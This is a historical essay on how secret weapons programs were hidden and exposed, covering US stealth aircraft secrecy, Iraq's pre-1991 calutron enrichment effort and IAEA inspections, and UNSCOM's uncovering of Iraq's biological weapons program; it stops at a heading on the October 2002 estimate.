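Early stealth flights took place at Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51, which the CIA had chosen in 1955 as a test site for the U-2. In 1962 a CIA official suggested photographing the base with American spy planes or satellites to find out what the Soviets might learn, according to documents collected by Richelson (2013). Satellites could photograph the runways and hangars, but not an aircraft that stayed indoors by day.

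The operational F-117s were based at Tonopah Test Range, another remote site in Nevada. They arrived at night in the holds of cargo planes. For eight years, crews who lived near Las Vegas flew to Tonopah by chartered airliner once a week, worked for four days, and could not tell their families where they had been. Early on, work often began at least an hour after sunset. The unit also flew A-7s, an older, unclassified attack jet, so outsiders had an ordinary explanation for its pilots and maintenance crews.

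The money was hidden in classified budgets under the name Senior Trend. The program eventually cost $6.56 billion. A few members of Congress knew what the money was for and had to persuade their colleagues to approve spending they could not explain.

Secrecy limited how the Air Force could use the F-117. It nearly used the plane in the April 1986 raid on Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal that the plane existed. The US government had not told even Britain about it until late 1985.

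Flying only at night may also have put pilots at greater risk. F-117s crashed in July 1986 and October 1987, killing both pilots. The main cause each time was spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of the aircraft's position and motion. The cockpit layout also contributed. The wing's commander later said a pilot's first flight was much easier in daylight.

The first crash happened in California, outside the Nevada ranges. The Air Force sealed off the area and would not say what had come down. Reporters could tell that the Air Force was hiding an aircraft but still did not know what it looked like.

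### What outsiders got right and wrong

Journalists estimated the F-117's numbers and cost fairly accurately. *What You Don't See Is What You Get*, an article published before the government acknowledged the aircraft, put the fleet at 50 or more aircraft costing about $40 million to $50 million each. The Air Force later gave a total of 59, at $42.6 million each.

Outsiders' guesses about the aircraft's shape were much less accurate. In 1986 the Testors company sold a popular model kit of an "F-19 stealth fighter" with smooth, rounded lines, while the real aircraft was made of flat panels set at odd angles. That summer the Pentagon's research chief, Donald Hicks, said that there was no F-19 program and joked about prosecuting the toy company for false advertising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Data Loss Brings Halt in Lockheed Funds*. His denial was literally true, since the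 aircraft was called the F-117.

According to rumors, the kit's designers had used secret documents missing from Lockheed. Hicks dismissed the rumors, and the kit's inaccuracy suggests he was right. But the missing documents were a real security failure, and Lockheed executives admitted to Congress that they had made serious management errors.

The photograph released in November 1988 showed the F-117's flat panels, but at an angle that obscured its proportions. Five months later, *Aviation Week* published a grainy telephoto picture that revealed the full outline and the sweep of the wings, according to the magazine's *From The Archives*.

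The F-117's performance took longer to establish, even for senior officials. In Panama in December 1989, one of two F-117s missed its target by 325 yards after a confused change of plan. Washington received reports of "direct hits," and Defense Secretary Richard Cheney ordered an investigation after seeing pictures of the craters. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Defense Department claimed that 80 percent of the F-117's bombs had hit their targets. In 1997 congressional auditors put the figure between 41 and 60 percent. In 1999 an F-117 was lost in the Balkans and, according to Richelson, turned over to Russia.

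### Tacit Blue and the B-2

Tacit Blue, a test aircraft never used in war, stayed secret much longer than the F-117. Northrop began work on it in 1978 to test whether an aircraft with curved surfaces could also avoid radar. It flew 135 times between February 1982 and 1985, and the Air Force did not make it public until 1996. Only one aircraft existed, so it needed no production line or operational squadron. Bird of Prey, a later test aircraft, was begun in 1992. The Air Force acknowledged it in 2002, when its design methods had become standard practice.

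The B-2 was too expensive to hide in the same way. In the early 1980s, the press report *Stealth Technology* already described plans for 110 stealth bombers at an estimated cost of $30 billion, but mentioned a stealth fighter only as something the Air Force was reportedly developing. The B-2 was also meant to deter a nuclear attack, which it could do only if Moscow knew about it. President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, said that "there's no deterrence in a black program."

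The Air Force hid the B-2 bomber's appearance and performance. In spring 1988 it released a drawing that confirmed the B-2 was a flying wing, an aircraft with no separate body or tail. Time (1988) reported that the drawing deliberately obscured several details, including the engine exhausts. The first B-2 went on display that November, eight months before it flew. The F-117 flew for more than seven years before the Pentagon acknowledged it.

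### What Moscow knew

Westwick dates Soviet awareness of stealth to 1975, within a year of the first studies, and says it came from reading the American trade press. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had also supplied some of the theory. In 1962 he published a method for calculating how radar waves scatter from sharp edges, which earlier theory had handled poorly. The US Air Force translated his work in 1971, and designers at Lockheed and Northrop used it to predict how visible an aircraft would be to radar before building it. The Soviet authorities had neither classified the work nor used it.

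The Soviet Union also spied on American aerospace companies. In December 1984 the FBI arrested Thomas Cavanagh, a Northrop engineer who had tried to sell stealth documents to undercover agents he believed were Soviet officers.

Soviet publications on stealth relied heavily on Western journalism, at least openly. *On the Program to Design 'Invisible' Aircraft* (Ionov, 1983), published in a Soviet air-defense journal, used information attributed to the foreign press. A CIA paper of August 1988 found that Bill Sweetman, a British-born reporter, accounted for 40 percent of the Western press references in Soviet writing on stealth, according to The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*. The CIA thought the Soviets probably understood the American programs well, but unclassified Soviet articles could not show what Soviet intelligence had learned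 by other means.

Knowing that stealth aircraft existed was not enough to plan a defense against them. Westwick reports that published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 0.000001 to 5 square meters. Because detection range varies with the fourth root of cross-section, a radar that could detect the larger target at 200 miles would detect the smaller one only at about four miles. The CIA did not entirely mind such leaks, because the mixture of fact and fantasy made Soviet analysts' work harder.

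The secrecy confused American analysts too. A Top Secret US estimate from August 1985 on how the Soviets might respond to stealth included a badly inaccurate drawing from *Aviation Week*. Richelson takes this as a sign that the Air Force may have kept its stealth data from the analysts or limited how they could use it.

The Soviet Union made slower progress on stealth aircraft than the United States. *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction*, a CIA paper from February 1984, judged that Soviet scientists understood the theory about as well as Americans did but had not matched the best American results. The agency was sure there had been no Soviet stealth program in the 1970s and thought serious research had probably begun in the early 1980s. By 1988 it believed the Soviets might have reached the prototype stage. Russia did not unveil its first stealth fighter prototype until 2009, though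 the Soviet collapse accounts for some of the delay.

Westwick argues that Soviet strategists saw some of the military consequences of stealth before the Americans did. They combined stealth with precision weapons in a theory of how future wars would be fought. They could do this without knowing the F-117's shape, because the theory depended only on stealth working. The Soviet reaction helped American analysts see what stealth might mean for nuclear doctrine. In workshops that began in 1982 and in later studies, the Americans argued that accurate conventional weapons could take over many tasks once assigned to nuclear ones.

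### What secrecy cost and gained

Westwick estimates that security added perhaps 15 percent to the cost of the B-2. New employees drew pay for weeks or months while they waited for clearances. Compartmentation also slowed the work by separating the B-2's designers from the people building it. DARPA and the Air Force kept Lockheed's and Northrop's teams apart, but after Lockheed proposed a flying wing for what became Tacit Blue, DARPA managers hinted to Northrop that it should consider the idea. Northrop later used it for the B-2.

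The costs to democratic oversight are harder to measure. Most members of Congress were voting on budgets for aircraft they did not know existed.

Westwick also credits secrecy with speeding up Lockheed's work, because it kept away auditors, company bureaucracy and most of Congress. Have Blue flew 20 months after its contract, and the F-117 31 months after its own. The B-2 gives reason to doubt that secrecy was the main cause, since it was also highly classified but took about eight years from contract to first flight and ran over budget. The B-2 was larger and more difficult to build, and Northrop's engineers complained of constant government audits. Lockheed probably benefited at least as much from having a small team and borrowing parts from existing aircraft.

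### Why the program outlasted its leaks

Both secrecy and manufacturing skill protected the American advantage. Kelly Johnson said the Soviets could not have copied his earlier SR-71 spy plane even with the blueprints, because they could not work titanium well enough. Stealth aircraft needed very precise surfaces and coatings that were difficult to work with, and a rival could not learn to make these from magazine articles.

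The sensitive flying also took place at a few remote bases, where no inspectors had a right to enter the hangars. The F-117's crews were thoroughly screened volunteers. They had less reason than Vladimir Pasechnik to turn against their government, since their work was legal and they knew what it was for. Some could still have sold secrets for money, as Cavanagh tried to do.

The U.S. government could also choose when to announce information. In 1980 it confirmed what the press had already reported and kept the rest secret. A National Academy of Sciences panel recommended a similar approach in 1982, calling for "high walls around narrow areas." This worked for stealth because the government could acknowledge the program without revealing its most valuable secrets, which were how the aircraft were made and how well they worked.

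### The four dates

The stealth program's *start* date is 1974, when DARPA and the Air Force began the first studies. *First suspicion* came in 1975, if Westwick is right about how the Soviets read the trade press.

The date of *confident assessment* is uncertain because most of the evidence is American judgments about what Moscow knew. Soviet intelligence had official confirmation of the program by August 1980. It could have learned the rough scale of the bomber plan from newspapers soon afterward, and the rough size of the F-117 fleet before the Pentagon acknowledged the aircraft in 1988.

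The stealth program as a whole became public in August 1980, about six years after it began. The F-117 became public in November 1988, almost ten years after the decision to build it, and Tacit Blue in 1996, after about 18 years.

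## Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France and was about to start up. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. The American stealth bases were not subject to inspection, but Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors came twice a year to Tuwaitha, the research center where Osirak had stood. Iraq developed enrichment machines there for most of a decade without the inspectors finding out.

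Nobody outside Iraq has established what Iraq meant to do with Osirak. Albright (1997) reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that Iraqi scientists calculated in 1979 that the reactor could make at most 2 kilograms of plutonium a year. Unofficial French estimates were about twice as high, and Israeli ones about four times as high. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the British-trained physicist who led the enrichment program, later insisted that Iraq had obeyed every rule at the reactor. Davis and Kay (1992), two inspectors who served in Iraq, wrote in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that such conversations had a "we hadn't cheated yet" flavor.

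Jafar also said that the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without the 1981 Israeli attack. He had an interest in blaming Israel, and Iraqi scientists had been studying enrichment before the attack. But Iraq's leaders approved the program within months of the attack, which supports his claim.

### The machines Iraq chose

Iraq's first choice was the calutron, a machine that sends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of uranium-235 slightly more than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two land in different places. The United States had used calutrons to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned them for a cheaper method and declassified much of the technology. An Iraqi study in 1981 found that calutrons suited the country well. The science was published, export controls did not cover the main equipment,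 and inexperienced engineers could manage large stationary machines more easily than small, fast-spinning ones. Iraq also had cheap electricity to spare.

The same study judged gas centrifuges too difficult, but in 1987 a group that had fallen out with Jafar's began working on them. From 1988, German experts supplied the group with secret drawings, components and advice. About 20 Iraqis took training courses at a German centrifuge company in 1989, where they slipped into classified areas and copied the layout of the piping. The company canceled a second round of courses in 1990 because the West German government was growing suspicious. A. Q. Khan also offered Iraq help that year.

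Iraq built its first calutrons at Tuwaitha. In 1987 it hired a Yugoslav firm to build a full-scale plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad, and Iraqi builders then used the same plans for a second plant at Ash Sharqat, farther north. If an enemy found and destroyed one plant, the other might survive. Work on the bomb itself centered on Al Atheer, south of Baghdad, and went by the cover name Petrochemical-3.

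### How large it was and how far it got

Davis and Kay reported that the program employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that its equipment and staff may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion between 1981 and 1991. These figures are rough. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) gave a total of 10,000 or more people, and Albright says only that the enrichment work cost more than $1 billion. Albright thinks the key people probably numbered a few hundred.

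Despite this effort, Iraq had made almost no bomb material by January 1991. Its calutrons had produced about 1,300 grams of enriched uranium, enriched to an average of about 7 percent at Tuwaitha and 4 percent at Tarmiya, far short of weapons grade. Tarmiya had room for 90 calutrons but contained eight, and in their best month, November 1990, those eight achieved about 5 percent of their planned output.

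Iraq enriched a few grams of uranium beyond 20 percent in 1989. Khidhir Hamza, a former senior official in the program, called this a trick to quiet critics of Jafar's delayed project. If he was right, Iraq's leaders did not know accurately how well the calutrons worked.

The centrifuge group had reliable prototypes but was still a few years from a working plant. The weapon design was also unfinished, and the bomb would have been too big for Iraq's missiles.

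In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders also ordered a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards and make one bomb from it within six months. The work was several months behind schedule when Gulf War bombing stopped it. Outsiders learned of the program only after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programs, defected in 1995.

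| Who made the estimate | When | Time to a bomb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US intelligence analysts, according to the New York Times | 1990 | Under a year for one crude device in a crash program; 5 to 10 years for regular production |
| Ahmed Hashim, a Washington consultant quoted by the New York Times | 1991 | A fairly sophisticated weapon by 1993 or 1994 |
| Davis and Kay | 1992 | 18 to 30 months to enough material for one bomb |
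| Albright | 1997 | One device from reactor fuel by mid-1991 or the end of that year; enough calutron uranium no earlier than 1992 or 1993, and probably a year or two later |

The inspectors' early estimates were too pessimistic partly because they misunderstood the word "availability." In 1991 Iraqis told them that the Tuwaitha calutrons had an availability of 35 percent, which the inspectors took to mean that the machines ran at full output 35 percent of the time. The Iraqis meant that a machine was collecting at least some uranium for 35 percent of each run. Using monthly progress reports that inspectors later seized, Albright calculated that the machines' production in 1990 was equivalent to running at full output only 15 percent of the time. Jafar, who was proud of the calutrons, had also led inspectors to believe that he had solved many of the machines' problems.

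By Albright's figures, the American estimate of 1990 was more accurate than it seemed just after the war. The analysts had not known about the calutrons or the crash program, yet they were roughly right about how soon Iraq could build a single bomb, and perhaps only a few years off about regular production.

### What inspectors could see at Tuwaitha

Before 1991, inspectors checked only the declared nuclear material, even at declared sites. At Tuwaitha, they visited two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992), these took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the war, was surprised to find "a whole, new area" that safeguards inspectors had never entered (Washington Institute, *Iran's Nuclear Activities*, 2002). Iraq had done most of its secret development work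 there.

No government is known to have asked the IAEA for a special inspection in Iraq or offered evidence for one. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services, so its inspectors, who had access to Tuwaitha, did not exchange information with the people who had satellite images of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work there, but the agency had no hard information.

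Iraq deceived inspectors even at its Soviet-built reactor, which it had declared. It secretly made about 3 grams of plutonium there by fueling a bundle meant only for display, and got another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. The total was far too little for a weapon. Davis and Kay call Iraq's nuclear program the first known case of a country using the Non-Proliferation Treaty as cover for an all-out effort to build nuclear weapons.

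### Why analysts dismissed calutrons

Western intelligence services knew that Iraq was trying to enrich uranium, but they were looking for centrifuges, which several advanced countries used. American analysts had discounted calutrons because the machines had been slow and inefficient in the 1940s. Davis and Kay call this a major error and blame the IAEA and independent experts as well as the intelligence services. Even after inspectors began to find the evidence, some specialists found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied on calutrons.

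Calutrons are a poor choice for making cheap reactor fuel, but Iraq wanted a small amount of bomb material, was willing to pay heavily for it, and preferred equipment that exporters were not watching. Thorne points out that computers and decades of work on particle accelerators had also made calutrons much more practical for anyone who did not mind the cost. Analysts who judged calutrons by their World War II performance missed these improvements too.

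The Tarmiya plant didn't look important from above. It had no air defenses or rows of fences, and Iraq had buried the power lines, although the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone. US support for Iraq in its war with Iran may also have made American officials less eager to investigate.

Davis and Kay leave open whether the amount of equipment Iraq bought for its calutrons should have raised suspicion. Only the quantities were unusual, since an ordinary laboratory might have ordered any of the items.

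### What the coalition bombed

The US-led coalition knew little about Iraq's nuclear program when it went to war in January 1991. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), its target list had only two nuclear targets on January 16, just before the bombing began. UN inspectors eventually found more than 20 nuclear sites, including 16 they called main facilities. The Washington Institute puts the number at 30, presumably using a looser definition. The target list may have left out sites that analysts suspected, but the gap is still very large.

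The coalition found more sites as the war went on, partly by luck. Analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets into its largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, which convinced planners that the site mattered. Later raids destroyed Tarmiya and the identical buildings at Ash Sharqat, though the coalition still did not know what the plants were for.

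Bombers also hit Al Atheer. They never attacked Al Furat, where Iraq intended to make centrifuges, because US officials thought it was a general industrial plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991).

### How the program came to light

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons programs and give inspectors access to any site. Iraq accepted because it had just lost the Gulf War. On April 18 it declared that it had no material usable in nuclear weapons. Nine days later it admitted having some nuclear material and facilities that the IAEA had not known about.

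The first inspectors arrived in mid-May and located most of the reactor fuel. Iraqis had buried some of it in farmland during the bombing and readily showed the inspectors where. At Tuwaitha, Iraqis had stripped the wrecked buildings, burned records and scattered debris from elsewhere over the remains. This was good evidence of a cover-up but did not reveal what had been hidden. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to have made electrical transformers, the team noticed a power supply far too large for that purpose. The layout ruled out centrifuges and missiles, but the inspectors still had no firm explanation for the power supply.

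An electrical engineer who fled Iraq during the inspectors' first visit claimed to have worked on a huge calutron project. Most experts considered calutrons obsolete, so one defector's story would have been easy to doubt on its own, but it explained the electricity at Tarmiya. Veterans of the wartime American calutron program also studied the team's photographs of the buildings. The story explained some puzzling satellite images too. As soon as the inspectors left, Iraqis had dug up large metal discs near Tuwaitha and taken them away. The discs were probably parts of calutron magnets.

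A second team set out in June to find the discs. On June 23 guards kept it out of a military camp, but the inspectors could hear heavy machinery moving inside. When Iraq let them in three days later, the camp was empty. On June 28 the team arrived without notice at another camp, near Fallujah, and guards again refused to open the gates. But the guards let some inspectors climb a water tower, and from there the inspectors saw a convoy leaving by the back. Others drove around the camp, caught up with about 100 trucks and photographed the equipment on them. Iraqi security men shot at the photographers and searched them but did not get the film.

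The pictures proved that Iraq was hiding a large program, but not how much uranium it had enriched or whether it was designing a bomb. Under threat of further UN action, Iraq declared its calutron, centrifuge and chemical enrichment work on July 7. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, but maintained that it had complied with the treaty.

Inspectors also wiped dust from equipment and sent it to laboratories. *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards*, a 1995 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, states that these samples played a key part in disproving Iraq's cover stories. But traces can be hard to interpret. A United Nations report on the October 1991 inspection states that samples from four places in and around Tuwaitha regularly contained uranium enriched to 93 percent, and that this uranium differed from French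 uranium. Iraq's calutrons had never come close to that level, so the samples could show that someone had handled such uranium there, but not that Iraq had made it.

The proof of a weapons program came from Iraq's own records, which it had been moving around to keep them from the inspectors. On September 23 and 24, a team led by Kay searched two buildings in central Baghdad, acting on intelligence that a Pentagon official said included a tip from another defector. The team found reports on bomb design in the first building. The second held purchasing and personnel records and was across the street from hotels that inspectors had been using for months. Iraqi forces then held the team in the parking lot for four days in front of television cameras. Inspectors had carried some documents out under their clothes, and they read parts of them to headquarters over the phone.

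Iraq denied its weapons research and the purpose of the Al Atheer site until inspectors had the documents. It acknowledged the research on October 14 and the site's purpose a week later. Thorne noticed that once Iraqi leaders decided to give up a particular deception, their staff cooperated completely.

Most of this evidence was useful because inspectors could combine it with what they already had. The engineer's account explained the discs and the power supply, and the search for the discs led to the photographs that forced the July declaration. The inspectors also needed the right to visit a military camp unannounced, which no country had granted the IAEA in peacetime. Without the war, the engineer might still have defected, but the inspectors would have had much more trouble checking the story.

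### Were there signs from 1979?

Some critics argue that Western governments had enough warning. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (2008), by Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, includes a study by the physicists Andre Gsponer and Jean-Pierre Hurni. In spring 1979, when Gsponer was working at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, an Iraqi engineer asked his colleague Klaus Freudenreich for construction details of an unusually large magnet. The engineer had come on behalf of Jafar, who had worked with Freudenreich at CERN earlier in the decade. He said that Iraq was interested in storing energy, but the magnet was a conventional one, and storing energy would have required a superconducting magnet. Gsponer concluded that Iraq wanted to build calutrons.

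Gsponer was probably right. Hamza later said that Iraq had collected magnet-design software from CERN in the 1970s, and Albright also dates Iraq's first calutron-related work to that decade. CERN's director general objected that the engineer had received only published information and that Iraq eventually chose a different magnet design, but neither point is strong evidence of why Iraq wanted the information.

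But Gsponer's warning about Iraq never reached the public. In 1980 he drafted a paper for delegates to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that mentioned Iraq's "strong interest in the technology of large magnets," but he then cut the whole chapter on enrichment. He was a young, unknown physicist with no source to cite, and he feared for his safety and that of his former colleagues because Israel was using violence to stop Iraq's nuclear purchases. He told the story publicly only in 1995. A newspaper article from that year, reprinted in the same volume, states that the 1980 paper mentioned Iraq, but Gsponer and Hurni's account contradicts this.

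Gsponer and Hurni also suspect that Western intelligence knew about the calutrons and let the program continue until it could justify the use of force. The conduct of the war is strong evidence against this. If planners had known what Tarmiya was, they would have had every reason to bomb it at once, but they learned of its importance only through a diverted plane. The first IAEA team after the war was also looking for centrifuges, because governments had told it to expect them.

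Their claim that the failure was partly one of interpretation is better supported. American studies in the late 1970s, unpublished at the time, had concluded that a country could use calutrons to make bomb material, so analysts had access to the idea. Albright wrote in 1993 that intelligence agencies had known enough before the invasion of Kuwait to justify some kind of intervention. Analysts also knew of the buildings at Tarmiya and Al Furat but misjudged their purpose. The CERN visit is weaker evidence, since a single question about a magnet would have meant little to anyone who had already ruled out calutrons.

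### The Additional Protocol

Iraq's deception led the IAEA to start looking for undeclared nuclear work as well as checking what states declared. The first part of this reform, called Program 93+2, used powers the agency already had. For example, the agency asked states to report a new nuclear facility 180 days before construction began, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived, as the old rule required.

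The second part required new legal authority, which the Additional Protocol of 1997 provided. A state that accepts the protocol must report all its work related to nuclear fuel, even work that involves no nuclear material, and give inspectors more ways to look for undeclared sites. Under these rules, inspectors could have asked to see the rest of Tuwaitha.

The IAEA also began using intelligence from governments. In a discussion published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, safeguards veterans recall that over time much of this information came at the agency's request.

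The protocol binds only states that accept it, and the Washington Institute reported in 2002 that Iran had refused. Even with the new techniques, inspectors need some idea of where to look, because environmental sampling can detect a small enrichment plant from at most about 30 kilometers away, a short distance in a large country.

### The four dates

The start date used here is late 1981, when Iraq's leaders approved secret enrichment. According to Iraq, it formally decided to build a weapon in 1988, but by then it had been working toward bomb material for more than six years.

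*First suspicion* came before the program started, since Israel already believed in June 1981 that Iraq wanted a bomb. Iraq hid its methods, its main sites and the scale of the work, but it never managed to hide its ambition.

*Confident assessment* came in September 1991, when seized documents established that Iraq was designing a weapon. Iraq had admitted the scale of its enrichment work in July.

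The public learned the scale of Iraq's program almost as soon as the inspectors did, about ten years after it began, because the inspectors reported to the United Nations. The July declaration made the calutrons public, and the standoff in the Baghdad parking lot revealed the weapons work. By contrast, Western governments had kept Pasechnik's evidence about Biopreparat private for more than two years.

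## Iraq after 1991: a hidden program found, then one that did not exist

The UN Security Council sent two groups of inspectors to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with biological and chemical weapons and with missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometers. UNSCOM needed four years to establish that Iraq had run a large biological weapons program. In 2002 the American and British governments accused Iraq of having weapons that no longer existed.

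Iraq first claimed that ten people had done defensive research on three kinds of bacteria at a single site until 1990. It denied ever having had biological weapons.

### 39 tonnes of growth medium

Late in 1994, according to the Middle East Policy Council, UNSCOM discovered that an Iraqi government purchasing office had imported large amounts of growth medium, a nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. UNSCOM gave the figures in a United Nations (1995) report the following April. The office had bought nearly 39 tonnes in 1988, supposedly so that hospitals could diagnose infections, but Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four or five years, so hospitals could have used about one tonne before the guarantee ran out.

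The packaging was also wrong for hospitals, which normally buy growth medium in packages of a kilogram or less because it spoils soon after opening. Iraq's medium had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order left out the types that hospitals use most and included types suited to producing anthrax and botulinum toxin. Iraq called the order a one-time mistake, but UNSCOM learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990.

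Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq claimed it had sent the rest to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it after the Gulf War, along with the paperwork. It said regions without riots, such as Baghdad, had received none. Officials had earlier produced delivery documents, then admitted they had "recreated" them.

UNSCOM also doubted Iraq's claim that a plant called Al Hakam made animal feed. Iraq had built the plant in great secrecy, let no foreign contractor visit, and lied on an import certificate about where one of its fermenters was going. The plant's animal house had costly air filters that made sense for work with infectious material but not for feeding animals.

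As with the calutron parts, many of these purchases were suspicious only because of their size. This time, UNSCOM could demand to know how Iraq had used what it bought, and check each answer against hospital records, suppliers' files and warehouse stocks. A review in autumn 1994 led it to a "firm assessment" that Iraq's biological declarations were fundamentally wrong, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation of the war. UNSCOM reached that conclusion before any senior Iraqi official had defected.

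### A partial admission and a defection

The book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* uses recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, captured by American forces in 2003, to show what his advisers told him. In May 1995 Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, recommended admitting to a past biological program. France and Russia wanted to ease the economic sanctions on Iraq, but could not defend such a large gap in Iraq's account. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, advised against revealing that Iraq had put the agents into weapons. He suggested asking specialists how to explain away the 17 tonnes of bacterial growth medium.

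On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological program and produced agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. It repeated the denial in a formal declaration on August 4. It was also threatening to stop cooperating unless the Security Council moved toward lifting sanctions by the end of the month.

Kamel fled to Jordan on August 7. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reports that on August 13 an Iraqi minister invited UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, back to Baghdad and blamed Kamel for hiding information. It also reports that on August 17 Iraq withdrew its two-week-old declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the Gulf War.

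Three days later, as Ekéus was about to leave for the airfield, an Iraqi general suggested that he stop at a farm that had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house Ekéus's team found boxes containing well over half a million pages of documents, along with microfiches, videotapes and weapon components. Most of the pages concerned the nuclear program. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge research, later wrote that Iraqi officials had collected the material and put it there themselves.

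### What Kamel added

Iraq had already admitted to the weapons and handed over the documents when Ekéus first met Kamel on the evening of August 22, so Kamel's testimony to the UN cannot have prompted those disclosures. Iraq made them because its leaders had to assume that he would tell everything. On August 14 an Iraqi official had listed the programs Kamel knew about and noted which ones Iraq had declared.

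UNSCOM's accounting had already exposed the biological program and pushed Iraq into the July admission, but it had not established how many weapons there were. Inspectors suspected that Iraq had made some and pressed it about them in July. Even so, according to a 2004 CIA review, the extent of the work on bombs, warheads and spray tanks surprised the inspectors.

The defection also revealed more about Iraq's chemical weapons, where UNSCOM thought it had little left to find. In June 1995, UNSCOM had reported a good overall picture of Iraq's chemical and missile programs, according to vLex's *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*. Iraq had said that it made the nerve agent VX only in laboratory quantities in 1987 and 1988. Documents from the farm showed that VX work had run from 1985 to the end of 1990, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had produced VX on an industrial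 scale. Iraq had long admitted to having other chemical weapons, which probably made it easier to hide how far it had got with VX.

Kamel's own testimony was uneven. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), he denied that Iraq had run a crash program to make a bomb from reactor fuel, although Iraq had just admitted to it and he had ordered it himself. He said the VX program had ended with the Iran-Iraq War in 1988, which the documents contradicted. He also called Khidhir Hamza, the former nuclear official who accused his colleagues of exaggerating their progress, "a professional liar."

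Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed all its biological and chemical weapons after inspections began, and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical ones. Iraq had kept missile blueprints and two launchers. He was right that the biological and chemical weapons were gone, which was the question that mattered most later. But he had spent years organizing the concealment and was wrong on other points, so UNSCOM had good reason to want proof.

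### The four dates of the biological program

The start date used here is 1985, when Iraq revived biological weapons work after an earlier attempt ended in 1978. *First suspicion* came no later than April 1991, when the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any biological weapons. *Confident assessment* came in the first half of 1995, when UNSCOM's experts determined that the program was very large. *Public exposure* followed that summer with Iraq's admissions.

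The program stayed hidden for about ten years, even though UN inspectors were at work in Iraq for the last four of them.

### Why Iraq could not prove it had disarmed

In summer 1991 Saddam ordered the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons but did not preserve the records that could have proved they were destroyed, according to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*. He was following Kamel's advice to declare only what the UN already knew. Iraq expected inspections to be short and planned to make its false declarations true by getting rid of whatever contradicted them.

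An accurate record of what Iraq had destroyed would also have shown what it had illegally made or kept. Iraq told UNSCOM that it had destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, when it had actually destroyed 83. The extra six helped conceal missile tests and efforts to build engines. Iraq also hid records of the missile propellant it had used and destroyed, because they would have revealed that it could make one of the ingredients itself.

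By the time Iraq wanted to prove that it had destroyed its biological weapons, it no longer could. Iraqi officials said the order to destroy them had been given orally in May or June 1991, but nobody could remember the exact date. In August 1995 they showed inspectors a site where they said they had destroyed the warheads, then changed their story and could not identify the correct site.

In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes Iraq's position as a "cheater's dilemma," in which further revelations made the lifting of sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Saddam's weak control over his officials made this worse, because they feared that disclosing something new would anger him even when he had authorized it. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had led the uranium enrichment program, said that "one cover-up led to another"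 (from a book by Gudrun Harrer, quoted by Milan in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*).

*Sanctions with Inspectors* objects that this account blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. Iraq also had little reason to expect honesty to be rewarded. Its disclosures in August 1995 were largely genuine, but they convinced Western governments that Iraq was a skilled deceiver, and UNSCOM responded by investigating how Iraq had hidden things. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations. Saddam told his advisers they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes.

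The two explanations fit different years. Until August 1995, Iraq was still lying about large programs, and its declarations would have been false whatever the United States promised. After 1997, probably no disclosure by Iraq would have ended the sanctions.

Another common explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran and Israel to think he still had the weapons. The chapter reports no new evidence for this in the captured records. In a private meeting in 1998 he assured his colleagues that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw."

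### The estimate of October 2002

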